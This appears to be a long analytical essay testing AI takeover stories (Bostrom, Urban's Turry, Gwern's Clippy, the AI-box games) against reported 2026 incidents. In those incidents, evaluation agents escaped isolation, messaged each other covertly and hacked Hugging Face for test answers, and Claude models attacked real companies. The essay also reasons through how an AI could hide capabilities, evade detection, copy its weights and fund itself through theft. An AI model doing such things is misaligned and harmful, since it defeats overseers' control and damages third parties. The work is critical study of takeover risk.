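The fullest reply is *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI points out that Bostrom never claims an AI would be omnipotent. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though our power is limited, and an AI could have the same sort of advantage over us. Bostrom is also interested in practical abilities such as hacking and persuasion, which elephants lack despite their large brains. If "intelligence" means the ability to get things done, it does bring power.

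That is hard to deny, but it leaves the important question open.

 

MIRI itself says the claim that more intelligence always means more power is either too strong or, under this definition, trivial. It proposes five questions instead. Will the first superintelligence come from a self-improving system? Will some ability, such as programming, drive its own improvement? Will the improvements accelerate or keep stalling? Will they carry over to abilities like persuasion and hacking? How fast will all this happen? All five concern the self-improvement phase, before the AI has tried to get any money.

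MIRI is more convincing on speed, because the slower side in a contest can't ask the faster one to wait. MIRI also says that a person sent back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted could conceivably become dominant. But that person would arrive with equipment, while the AI has to acquire its own. The AI would also have to wait for replies and bank transfers, much as Yudkowsky's AI waits for deliveries. MIRI accepts that such delays could matter, and that humans could monitor the AI's progress more easily if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator.

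### Where the abilities come from

In 2014, the economist Robin Hanson asked on his blog, Overcoming Bias, how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could, in the earlier phase, become better at improving software than everyone else combined. In his view, a mind is a collection of thousands of useful parts, with no single place where an inventor could improve them all. He compared Bostrom's superintelligence to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who forges "industry" by himself. He complained that Bostrom assumes readers will find such an explosion likely enough to study, without arguing that they should expect one.

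Hanson also guessed that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks much too long, but his main question doesn't depend on that guess. If several companies improve their AIs at a similar pace, all of them may become extremely capable without any of them gaining a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

Other researchers had different doubts about the intelligence explosion. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a largely favourable review, reports that Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between spending on a technology and its rate of progress. It also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that AI might run into a wall of growing complexity, which could also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent. The premise remains disputed among people who take the danger seriously. *More Was Possible*,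 a review in Asterisk by one of them, calls the intelligence explosion probably their most controversial premise.

Hanson's post also suggests a problem with the order of Bostrom's phases. He thinks hardware advances drive most progress in software, because good ideas usually have to wait until computers are cheap enough to run them. If he is right, the AI may need much more hardware during the self-improvement phase, before it has the superpowers that are supposed to help it get hardware. Its developers could buy the machines, but they would then be financing the hardest part of the takeover and would have good reason to monitor how the machines were used.

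### The price of staying hidden

Bostrom's AI hides to avoid setting off alarms, so it can spend, earn and recruit only at a rate that draws no attention, however capable it is. A bank may ask questions if a new account suddenly receives millions. Each helper might also tell somebody. If 20 helpers each had a 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

Overcoming Bias describes a similar drawback for a whole project. A project that isolates itself stops others from building on its discoveries, but it also gives up revenue that would help it grow. Hanson discussed secrecy again in 2023, in *What are reasonable AI fears*, where he wrote that it is quite rare for a powerful technology to stay secret for long within one project. He wrote that sudden large advances and technologies that improve many abilities at once are also quite rare. A reader objected that these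 last two tend to go together, since an AI that could improve itself would progress quickly. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that secrecy would be any easier.

Moving slowly is also dangerous for the AI, because its developers may inspect, retrain or replace it for reasons unrelated to its plan. One commenter under *Superintelligence 8* noted that the AI can't get sensitive technical and military knowledge until people trust it, and that projects involving trial and error take time. He thought the delay could be long enough for a competing project to take off.

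Suppose an AI wants a million dollars and runs a 1% risk of discovery each week even if it does nothing conspicuous. Earning faster gets it there sooner but raises the weekly risk. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

| Weekly income | Weeks needed | Weekly risk of discovery | Total risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 1% | 63% |
| $30,000 | 33 | 2% | 49% |
| $100,000 | 10 | 10% | 65% |

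The middle pace is the safest here, and the AI still gets caught about half the time. A superintelligence would presumably avoid notice better, so its real risk could be much lower. But to choose the right pace, it would need to know how closely people were watching, and it couldn't work that out by thought alone.

The more the AI needs before it can stop hiding, the more this matters. Bostrom points out that if the AI could design a self-copying weapon that worked the first time, the initial stock could be microscopic. The covert phase might then involve little more than a parcel and an accomplice. If the AI needed years of experiments, it would have to conceal its purchases throughout. The AI in Gwern's Clippy story gives up stealth to move faster.

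An AI that seemed docile could avoid some of the trade-off by working openly for its developers. It would have to hide its aims but not its income, and the developers might gladly give it more computers as it became more useful. But they would also see how it used them, and could take them away.

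## Why do the engineers connect the handwriting robot to the internet?

Turry, the handwriting robot, is an AI of this docile kind. Its developers regularly ask what else it needs and try to provide it. Tim Urban told Turry's story on his blog, Wait But Why (2015), in the second half of an article about AI. He mainly wanted to show that an AI could destroy humanity while pursuing a harmless goal, without turning evil as AIs do in films.

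### A request for slang

Turry belongs to Robotica, a startup with 15 employees. It uses a mechanical arm to write the note "We love our customers. ~Robotica" over and over, photographs each attempt, and compares it with thousands of handwriting samples. Robotica hopes to sell it to companies that want their advertising letters to look handwritten. The engineers have told Turry to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep improving. They have also given it some new self-improvement code, a speech module, and a few books and articles to learn English from.

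The engineers routinely ask Turry what they could give it that would help with its mission. It usually asks for more handwriting samples or more memory, but one day it asks for a large library of casual English so that it can learn the slang and loose grammar people use. The obvious way to supply this is to connect Turry to the internet, but Robotica has a rule against connecting any self-learning AI, as do all AI companies in the story. The engineers connect it anyway, let it scan for an hour, and disconnect it.

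For a month, nothing seems to happen. Then everyone in the office starts coughing, and five minutes later they are all dead. The same thing happens all over the world, and by the end of the day humans are extinct. Turry goes on writing notes until stacks of them cover the Earth.

### Why the engineers break their own rule

The engineers quickly persuade themselves to connect Turry to the internet. Competitors are racing to build the first smart handwriting AI, and Turry is the most promising system Robotica has ever had. Loading samples of casual English by hand would take longer and work less well. The engineers also reason that Turry isn't dangerous yet, because it is still far below human intelligence, and that they can always disconnect it.

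Urban gives the engineers reasons to connect Turry to the internet, and readers can compare those reasons with how companies behave. None of them requires Turry to be clever, so a startup under pressure might also connect a machine that really was only good at handwriting.

Convenience is the weakest of the reasons. Over an office connection of 100 megabits a second, Turry could download at most 45 gigabytes in an hour. That is enough for more than seven billion words of plain text, but it fits on a memory stick, which an engineer could have filled on another computer and carried across the room. Robotica gives up its main safety rule to save very little work, though the decision is still believable because people in a hurry do skip small chores like this.

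OpenAI's developers once relied on a judgement much like Robotica's belief that Turry was too weak to be dangerous. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that answered questions by browsing the live web, both during and after training. The developers considered whether it might cause harm online, for example by editing Wikipedia to create a source it could cite. They thought the risk was very low, partly because the model seemed far too weak to get around its restrictions. They added that developers should face a higher burden of proof before giving more capable models web access, even in training.

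OpenAI had a second protection, because WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. Urban mentions no limit on what Turry can send. Robotica relies entirely on its estimate of Turry's intelligence, which it bases on Turry's behavior. If Turry is hiding its abilities, that estimate is useless and the engineers have no other protection.

They are right that they can disconnect Turry, and they do. But disconnecting it can't undo anything it did during the hour.

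*WebGPT* also shows that Urban expected too much caution from the industry. He imagined that every AI company followed a rule against connecting its AI to the internet, but less than seven years later a leading developer published a paper about training a model on the live web. Real engineers had no such rule to break, so this part of the story is easier to believe now than it was in 2015.

### What Turry does in an hour

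Later in the article, Urban explains that the engineers didn't realize Turry was already superintelligent when it made its request and was pretending to be less capable. Urban takes this deception from Bostrom's covert preparation phase. Turry had learned about the internet from its books and needed a connection for only a few minutes. It predicted exactly how the engineers would discuss the request and chose "the perfect request" to get connected.

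| What Turry does online | What it gains | What Urban offers in support |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into servers, electricity grids, banking systems and email networks | Computers, electricity and perhaps money | Its superintelligence |
| Tricks hundreds of people into carrying out parts of its plan | Unwitting helpers | Its skill at persuasion |
| Has DNA delivered to synthesis laboratories | The first self-copying nanobots | Nothing further |
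| Copies the most important parts of its code to cloud servers | Protection against being switched off | Nothing further |

Urban asserts all of these steps, relying on the superpowers he borrows from Bostrom. Urban doesn't say whether Turry takes any money from the banks, who pays for the cloud servers, or what the hundreds of people think they are doing.

An hour isn't absurdly short for a machine that thinks very fast and has planned in advance. Turry could send out at most 45 gigabytes in that time on the same office connection, so it may help that Urban has it copy only the most important parts of itself. The story also assumes that a superintelligence can run on the equipment of Robotica, a 15-person startup. If it can, a few hijacked computers elsewhere would probably be enough to run it too.

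The month of silence is harder to accept. Urban writes that Turry's thousands of plans went ahead "without a hitch". As with the helpers of Bostrom's AI, the risk of a leak grows with every person involved, and Turry tricks hundreds. A single report of an odd email would not lead anyone to a handwriting robot, so Turry could survive many small leaks. Break-ins at banks and power grids would be harder to hide, because those organisations employ people to look for intruders.

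The engineers' decision is easiest to understand if Turry is the simple machine they think it is, but the hour online is dangerous only if Turry is superintelligent. Urban makes both possible by having Turry hide its superintelligence. He says Turry went through a fast intelligence explosion, but doesn't explain how some self-improvement code and a handful of books led to one.

Urban then makes the engineers' decision seem less important than it is. He calls any human attempt to contain a superintelligence "laughable" and suggests that Turry could have sent signals by moving its own electrons around. Turry would then have escaped even if the engineers had refused its request, and used the internet only because that was more efficient. A reader who doubts the electron trick can still believe that a small company would connect its best product to the internet. The engineers' decision therefore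 supports the story better than Urban's claim that no decision could have stopped Turry.

### Could it have talked its way out?

If the engineers had said no, Turry might have tried to change their minds. Urban thinks a superintelligence could persuade an adult as easily as an adult persuades a four-year-old. The usual evidence for this kind of claim is the AI-box experiments, a series of games that Yudkowsky began playing in 2002.

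People had told Yudkowsky that an AI would be safe on a sealed computer with a single text channel to its programmers, who could refuse to release it. He offered to test this in a private online chat of at least two hours, in which he would play the AI and the other person would play the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did the same that July, with $20 at stake.

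Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped, so he won three out of five overall. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* page also lists 26 games played by Justin Corwin, who approached his opponents himself and set no time limit. He won some but not all of them.

After the first two games, Yudkowsky wrote down rules. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Neither may reveal what they said unless both agree. In a mailing-list message on 9 July 2002, Yudkowsky explained that he didn't want people to read the transcripts and decide they would not have been convinced. In another message, he said the purpose was to refute people who could not imagine anything a superhuman AI might say to change their minds.

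Secrecy may help with that purpose, but it prevents others from judging what persuaded the gatekeepers. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%, even if he had picked his opponents at random. Instead, the gatekeepers came to him, and most were probably more interested in arguments about AI than an ordinary security guard would be.

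The gatekeepers also had little reason to hold out. A gatekeeper who gave in lost a few dollars and got to see an interesting argument succeed. One who let Yudkowsky out later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the stakes, and that he still supported confining AIs where it made sense. Yudkowsky lost two of his three games for larger sums.

Yudkowsky was only one human with a few hours to talk, though. A real AI might be far more persuasive and have months to try, and its guards would have to refuse every time. The games are some reason to distrust people who are certain they could never change their minds, but they are very weak evidence of how often a trained guard with real responsibility would give in.

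Turry doesn't need to win an argument like this, because its developers ask it what it would like. They think they are giving a handwriting machine something to read, so nobody at Robotica decides to release an AI. Yudkowsky was testing the most difficult version of the problem, and under his rules this might not even count as a win. He says the gatekeeper must knowingly choose to let the AI go, so giving it "input-only access" to the internet is not enough, even if a real AI could obviously use that access to escape. He also rules out escapes that rely on lax security, such as persuading a night janitor who has a phone.

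### The Hugging Face break-in

By 2026, AI companies treated internet access as normal for their models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company disables it "for some tasks" when its models work on isolated virtual computers. In July 2026, OpenAI learned that this isolation had failed and that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

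The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 difficult tasks. OpenAI had not given them internet access, but it had let them download software packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI had tested this setup and believed it was secure. The agents, which were separate copies of its models working on different tasks, found ways to get online through the service. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to be working alone.

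On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed on the public internet. Over the next three days, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test.

OpenAI had overlooked more than the package service. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what this meant. They closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which wiped the agents' messages. The agents were online again by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

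OpenAI was also running the tests without many of the protections it uses in its public products, because it wanted to see what the models could do. Its systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning were off during the tests. The company later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The package service resembles Turry's hour online because the developers provided it to help the models with their work and thought they had limited the risk. No agent had to persuade anyone to open a connection. The break-in supports the first half of Urban's story and also shows that AI agents can break into another company's computers, which Urban only asserts.

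The agents had much narrower aims than Turry. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. This fits the finding in *Instrumental Choices* that agents take more shortcuts when the official route is blocked. Most of the agents already had the answer the test required but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it, so days of hacking did not improve their scores.

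The agents did gain some of the starting resources a takeover story needs. They gained access to other people's computers, including a foothold on the cloud platform Modal, and collected passwords and keys. In OpenAI's account, the closest they came to recruiting a person was a proposal to email a dataset's owner once, politely asking for access. Another agent rejected it because it would mean manipulating someone outside the test.

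Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, five days after the agents got into its servers. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company linked it to the break-in the next day. The early history is less certain because it comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked independent researchers at METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

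### Three more break-ins

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in total.

Nobody had decided to connect these models to the internet. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, and believed it, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The models had instructions to break into a fictional target, and when they came across real companies, they mostly assumed these were part of the exercise.

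The three models reacted differently when the evidence suggested that they were not in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing a harmful software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. The third, an internal model, stopped once it concluded that it had broken into a real company.

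Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It says none of the models tried to copy itself out or deliberately escape. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account. But the facts it gives support much of the conclusion, since the models were carrying out an attack they had been told to attempt. The models also differ greatly from Turry, which has its own plan and knows that the outside world is real.

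The incidents make Turry's month of silence look less far-fetched. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic did not discover it until late July. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Small companies can evidently miss an intruder for weeks, but Turry would also have to go unnoticed at banks and power grids, and in far more places at once.

In the Mythos 5 run, the model also made a small attempt to raise money. It needed an email address to publish its package, and a phone number to get the address. It could not find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, but all of them failed. It eventually found a free email service that would accept it. The model later got into a security company's systems.

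One run can't show how hard it would be for an AI to raise money if it made that a priority. But Mythos 5 could break into a company and not pay for a phone number, so its hacking skill did not automatically bring it money. It managed without money because someone was offering free email accounts. Urban gives Turry access to the banking system but never mentions how it would turn that access into money it could spend.

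## How does the AI in the 2022 Clippy story get its money?

Gwern explains how the AI gets its money in much more detail than Urban does. In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, the AI steals cryptocurrency, turns it into money it can spend and rents computers with it, all in one weekend. Gwern gives sums for most of these steps and links to real cases. The AI needs hundreds of millions of dollars mainly because it has decided to hurry, which also causes most of the problems with the plot.

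### The first night

MoogleBook, a fictional technology company, is training an AI called HQU. A researcher starts an overnight run to satisfy a reviewer of his paper, then goes out to bars. HQU has live access to the web because MoogleBook wants AIs that can work on any website and can't keep copies of every site. This is fairly realistic, since OpenAI had already let WebGPT browse the live web.

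At about three in the morning, HQU's abilities jump. It has read an old web page about Clippy, an AI that turns on its makers, and it begins to suspect it is Clippy. It works out that taking over the world would bring it more reward than anything it has done so far. It breaks into a badly coded website and copies its weights to the cloud machine that hosts the site. From then on, Gwern calls it Clippy.

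Gwern acknowledges that this takes a lot of luck. A breakthrough was unlikely in a model of HQU's size. Nobody is watching the logs at that hour, and the alarms that should detect a large transfer don't go off. (Gwern jokes that 50 terabytes is too little for MoogleBook's researchers to notice.) The cloud machine has barely enough storage, and its owner doesn't notice the AI there.

The hardest part to believe is that no alarm goes off. To move 50 terabytes between three in the morning and noon, Clippy would have to send about 12 gigabits a second, more than a hundred times the capacity of the office connection assumed earlier for Turry. Connections between data centres can carry that much, but a company that monitors its outgoing traffic at all should notice it.

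### Why Clippy hurries

Clippy can't tell whether anyone at MoogleBook has noticed its escape. Lying low could be fatal if somebody has, because there is only one copy to find. Otherwise, working patiently over years or decades would give it a better chance than rushing. Clippy feels sure that it got away unseen, but "it’s not 100.00% sure, and the rewards are enormous", so it decides to move fast. The researcher is in fact still asleep, and Gwern calls the decision an understandable mistake.

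Some invented numbers show how big a mistake it is. Suppose waiting succeeds 90% of the time if nobody has noticed and never if somebody has, while hurrying succeeds 50% of the time in both cases. Waiting is then the better choice unless the chance that somebody has noticed is above 44%, so an AI that feels almost sure that nobody has noticed should wait. The size of the reward makes no difference, because the reward is the same either way, unless Clippy would lose a great deal by getting it a few years later.

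Clippy has a better reason to hurry, which Gwern mentions only briefly. It is running on a stranger's machine, which an administrator could shut down at any time. If the risk of shutdown were 5% each week, Clippy would have about a 7% chance of lasting a year. A few spare copies on other neglected machines would remove most of this danger. Clippy begins copying itself that day but never reconsiders the decision to rush.

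Clippy considers earning money legally only on Sunday, after its first theft, when it already has several hundred million dollars. It thinks of setting up an outsourcing company or trading stocks, but rejects both because they take time.

### A flaw in a new currency

On Friday, Clippy chooses a new cryptocurrency that few people have examined, with a total market value of "a few billion". It is a zero-knowledge currency, which uses mathematical proofs to let the network confirm that a payment is valid without seeing its details. Clippy finds an error in the arithmetic behind the proofs and uses it to create new coins undetected, increasing the supply by more than 20%. It then sells the extra coins. By Saturday, the large sales have alarmed traders and the currency's developers, who soon identify the flaw, but Clippy has already moved its money elsewhere.

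Gwern supports this part with links to real thefts. In one, a mistake in a program that handled cryptocurrency cost its users $31 million. In another, the crypto firm Nomad lost nearly $200 million. (The Nomad theft took place in August 2022, months after the story came out, so Gwern must have added that link later.)

In the LessWrong discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a professional cryptography researcher objected to the flaw. Proofs of this kind use whole numbers. The approximate arithmetic that Gwern describes could lengthen a proof from about a second to minutes or hours, so no one builds them that way. Gwern replied that terrible design decisions are common in cryptocurrency, and that an inefficient design can help someone who has something to hide. In the story, the currency's designers planted the flaw to rob their customers, but Clippy exploits it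 before they do.

Hackers have since exploited an error very similar to the one in the story, though the reader is probably right that the story's exact error is unrealistic. Liquid Network is a payment system built on bitcoin, and every token on it is supposed to be backed by bitcoin. In September 2026, hackers used a software bug to create unbacked tokens and exchanged them for $320 million of other people's bitcoin. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reports in *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026) that they took about 4,000 of the 4,200 bitcoins in the reserve. The hackers said they meant well and returned 85% of the money within days, keeping $47 million.

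An AI would still have to find such a flaw. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic published a test of ten models on simulated copies of 405 contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Thieves had robbed all 405 of the real contracts. Between them, the models robbed 207 of the copies. The weaknesses were already known, and the models' training data may have described some of them.

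The same researchers then had two models examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and they found two new flaws worth a total of $3,694. Running one of the models, GPT-5, over all the contracts cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218. Models have become much better at hacking since then, as the Hugging Face break-in shows, so a similar search would probably find more today. But even a very capable AI would need luck to find a flaw worth hundreds of millions of dollars on its first day, in the first currency it examines, while running on a few hijacked machines, as Clippy does.

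Readers of the story also argued about how much its links prove. One called them a "Gish Gallop", a debating tactic that overwhelms an opponent with many weak arguments. Another answered that supporting each step of a single argument is different. The second reader has the better case, at least for the thefts. But each link supports only one step, and none involves a thief who stole this much, sold it and spent the proceeds in two days.

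### What the new coins are worth

If "a few billion" means $3 billion, an extra 20% of the coins is worth $600 million on paper. Gwern gives Clippy "several hundred million dollars" by Sunday, which allows for a large loss when it sells the coins, but the real loss would probably be even larger.

Clippy sells partly through liquidity pools. A pool holds a stock of coins and a stock of dollars, or of tokens worth a dollar, and a formula sets the price. A common formula keeps the number of coins multiplied by the number of dollars constant, so every sale lowers the price for the next one. If the pool starts with D dollars and coins of equal value, someone who sells coins with a paper value of S receives D × S ÷ (D + S), ignoring fees. For coins worth $600 million on paper, the arithmetic gives:

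| Dollars in the pool at the start | Clippy receives | Share of paper value |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $46 million | 8% |
| $100 million | $86 million | 14% |
| $300 million | $200 million | 33% |
| $600 million | $300 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | $375 million | 63% |

To get $300 million, Clippy needs a pool with $600 million in it, which is a fifth of the currency's total value. A new currency that few people have examined would be unlikely to have a pool that large. Creating more coins would hardly help, because Clippy can never take out more dollars than the pool contains. Clippy also sells coins on ordinary exchanges, but it can get only what buyers there will pay.

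The Liquid hackers avoided this problem because they didn't have to find buyers. They exchanged their tokens at full value for bitcoin from the reserve. The sums in the story would be much easier to accept if Gwern had given Clippy a currency it could redeem in the same way.

### Could Clippy keep the money?

Real thieves have stolen far more than Clippy does. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever and attributes it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group.

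A thief has to move quickly, before the stolen money is frozen. Money began leaving Binance at about 4:20 p.m. in New York. Billions of dollars of it were in stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar whose issuers can freeze them. The thieves rushed to exchange these for ether, which no company can freeze. In nearly 20 minutes, they turned $325 million of stablecoins into $285 million of ether, a loss of about 12%. The first freezes came at 5:14 p.m.

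Thieves can therefore move several hundred million dollars to where it can't be frozen in less than half an hour, which is good evidence for what Clippy does on Friday. But they lost an eighth of the value even though they were trading some of the most widely held cryptocurrencies in the world, whereas Clippy is selling coins that few people have heard of.

The thieves had less success with the rest. The two biggest stablecoin issuers, Tether and Circle, froze $2.7 billion, according to Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack*. The thieves moved other funds through more than 20,000 wallets in a week, but investigators could follow many of them. By 18 November, Binance had a list of 26,000 wallet addresses holding stolen assets, according to The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

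Freezing stolen money is much easier than getting it back. In late November, American prosecutors asked a court to let them confiscate $1.1 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026). American authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion in total, according to *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*, Texas Border Business' reprint of the announcement. But Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* reported that the first payment to reach Binance was only about $27.8 million, which is less than half of 1% of what the thieves took.

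Clippy plans to spend everything by Sunday night, so a slow effort to recover the stolen money would suit it. If a cloud company learned on Monday that a customer had paid with stolen money, it could close the account, but it couldn't take back the computing already used. The greater dangers to Clippy's plan are that the money is frozen within the hour or that exchanges refuse deposits from blacklisted wallets.

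Clippy also moves faster than the real thieves, having given itself only a weekend. The thieves prepared for months, and Binance said they used AI along the way. Three and a half weeks after the theft, $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), a technology site's report. If that figure is right, the thieves had left more than a third of the money where it was. A group working for a government can wait before spending what it has stolen.

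Most thefts are much smaller. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*, counted 325 incidents in the first ten months of the year. Excluding Binance, losses totaled $2.38 billion, an average of about $7 million each. Only five thefts brought in more than $290 million, and Clippy carries out two of about that size in three days. An AI willing to wait could do a great deal with $7 million, but at Clippy's rate of spending it would last less than nine minutes.

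### Renting the computers

On Saturday, Clippy buys all the cloud computing it can find. Large cloud companies normally expect a card or a bank transfer, so Clippy must first turn its cryptocurrency into ordinary money to buy from them. It also buys from resellers, and some smaller ones accept cryptocurrency directly.

Exchanges in most rich countries must by law verify their customers' identities. They usually ask for an identity document and a live picture of the customer's face, and they may ask where a large deposit came from. Cloud companies ask for less, and an email address, a phone number and a payment card are often enough to open an account. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, which suggests how little the law required of them at the time.

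Cloud companies rely more on spending limits than on identity checks. A new customer often can't rent large numbers of AI chips until an employee approves the request. Gwern knows this, and Clippy worries more about the limits than about the checks. It gets through the checks with credentials stolen from the computers it has hijacked, and it pays some computer owners to let it in. It also uses "human cutouts", people who act as its front. When a sales representative wants to talk, it joins a video call with an artificial face. In the story, this works because the technology for faking faces is mature and business "has been remote for years".

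These are real reasons, and Gwern links to research that supports some of them. In one experiment, researchers offered people money to run an unknown program on their own computers. At one cent, 22% of those who saw the offer ran the program, and at a dollar, 43% did.

The faked calls have become more believable since 2022. A North Korean operation that the FBI calls FaceStealer invites people to fake video meetings and shows them recorded footage of someone they know. Mint reported that it stole more than $400 million in 18 months. A sales representative should be easier to fool than those victims, because the representative has never met the customer.

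The difficulty is doing this for thousands of accounts in a day. Clippy spends $50 million an hour. If each new account could spend $10,000 an hour, which would be generous, it would need 5,000 accounts. If each account required a half-hour call, the sales staff would have to spend 2,500 hours on the phone on a Saturday, even if the AI could hold hundreds of conversations at once.

The sum is also hard to believe. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, had sales of about $108 billion in 2024, or roughly $12 million an hour. Clippy would be spending four times as much as all of Amazon's cloud customers combined. The market may be much bigger in the unspecified future year when the story takes place, but cloud companies would still notice if new customers rented all their spare machines in a single weekend.

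Gwern could have made Clippy's hourly spending much lower without changing the plot. $300 million lasts six hours at $50 million an hour, but it would last two and a half days at $5 million an hour, and Clippy would then need only 500 accounts. A separate problem is whether rented machines scattered across the internet could run Clippy at all.

### The second theft

Clippy spends the money on computing so that it can think for longer. Gwern assumes that ten times as much computing raises an AI's skill by about 200 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare their strength. That turns an even contest into one the AI wins about three times in four. Clippy has multiplied its computing by more than 100, which would raise its chances to about 91%. It uses the extra skill to look for a flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system. It finds one on Sunday and takes over about a billion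 devices.

By then, Clippy is running out of money, so it steals another half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency by deceiving employees of a game company. Gwern links here to a very similar real theft, in which hackers took roughly $540 million in March 2022 from Ronin Network, a project connected to the online game Axie Infinity. Khaleej Times' *Binance hack 2026* (2026) lists this theft among the biggest. The company behind the game took six days to notice, and Clippy expects its victims not to notice for a week.

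The second theft is the best supported of Clippy's ways of getting money, but the story would work almost as well without it. Clippy already controls a billion devices whose owners pay for the hardware and electricity. Gwern says little about how Clippy spends the half a billion dollars, except that some of its cryptocurrency helps hide what it is doing.

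## Could rented and hijacked computers run the Clippy AI?

Stolen money and hijacked devices help Clippy only if it can run on the computers it rents or hijacks. In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, rented chips increase Clippy's computing power more than 100-fold, and a billion hijacked devices then bring the total increase to more than 10,000-fold.

Gwern doesn't say what he is comparing these figures with, but it is probably the hardware that trained HQU, which was 4,096 chips of a fictional future type. Each chip is worth at least eight ordinary devices, so together they equal about 33,000. A billion devices is roughly 30,000 times as many. By the same calculation, Clippy needs about 3.3 million ordinary devices for its first 100-fold gain.

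### One slow machine

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model normally can't read its own weights. However, an agent that can open files on the computer where it runs could copy them. HQU can browse websites and write programs, but Gwern doesn't explain how it reaches the file that contains its weights.

The file is also very large. The table shows how long copying would take if nothing but the connection limited the speed.

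| Size of the model | 100 megabits a second | 1 gigabit a second | 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 terabytes (Clippy) | 46 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours |
| 500 gigabytes (1% of Clippy) | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 119 gigabytes (a model from 2026) | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

The model in the last row is Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights anyone can download. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues had AI agents copy this model from one computer to another.

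Clippy faces the same delay each time it sends out another full copy of itself, about 4.6 days at 1 gigabit a second.

In the meantime, Clippy has to run on a single machine, which Gwern writes it does "agonizingly slowly, as if running on a laptop". It may be even slower than that. A simple language model uses all its weights to produce each word or part of a word. If the machine reads 10 gigabytes a second from its drives, which is fast for one drive, it needs 83 minutes to read 50 terabytes of weights. At that speed, Clippy would take more than a day to write a 20-word command.

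Many newer models use only a small part of their weights at each step. If Clippy used 1% of its weights, it would take 50 seconds per word and could write the command in 17 minutes, which is fast enough for the plot.

Readers can't tell which kind of model Clippy is. One commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, knew most of the papers that Gwern links to but still couldn't work out how HQU was built. The commenter's questions included how many layers of search the researcher was running and whether HQU's model of the world carried over from one training run to the next. Some of the papers seemed irrelevant to the plot. Gwern says that HQU "groks" a set of tasks, meaning that it memorises its training examples and much later suddenly learns the general rule. The commenter saw no reason why the jump in ability had to happen this way. These objections make the links weaker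 evidence for HQU than for the cryptocurrency thefts, though they don't show that such a jump is impossible.

### Why the links between chips matter

An AI chip works quickly only with weights in its own memory. An H100, which many AI companies use, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even the 119-gigabyte model needs two H100s, and Clippy would need at least 625.

Developers can divide a model between chips in two main ways. One is to give each chip a few of the model's layers and have it pass its results to the next chip. The other is to divide every layer between several chips, which must combine their results before starting the next layer. The second method is faster if the links between the chips are good, but if the links are bad, the chips spend most of their time waiting. According to *Agora* (2026), which presents a system for training models over the internet, large-scale training normally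 assumes delays of less than 10 microseconds and links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second.

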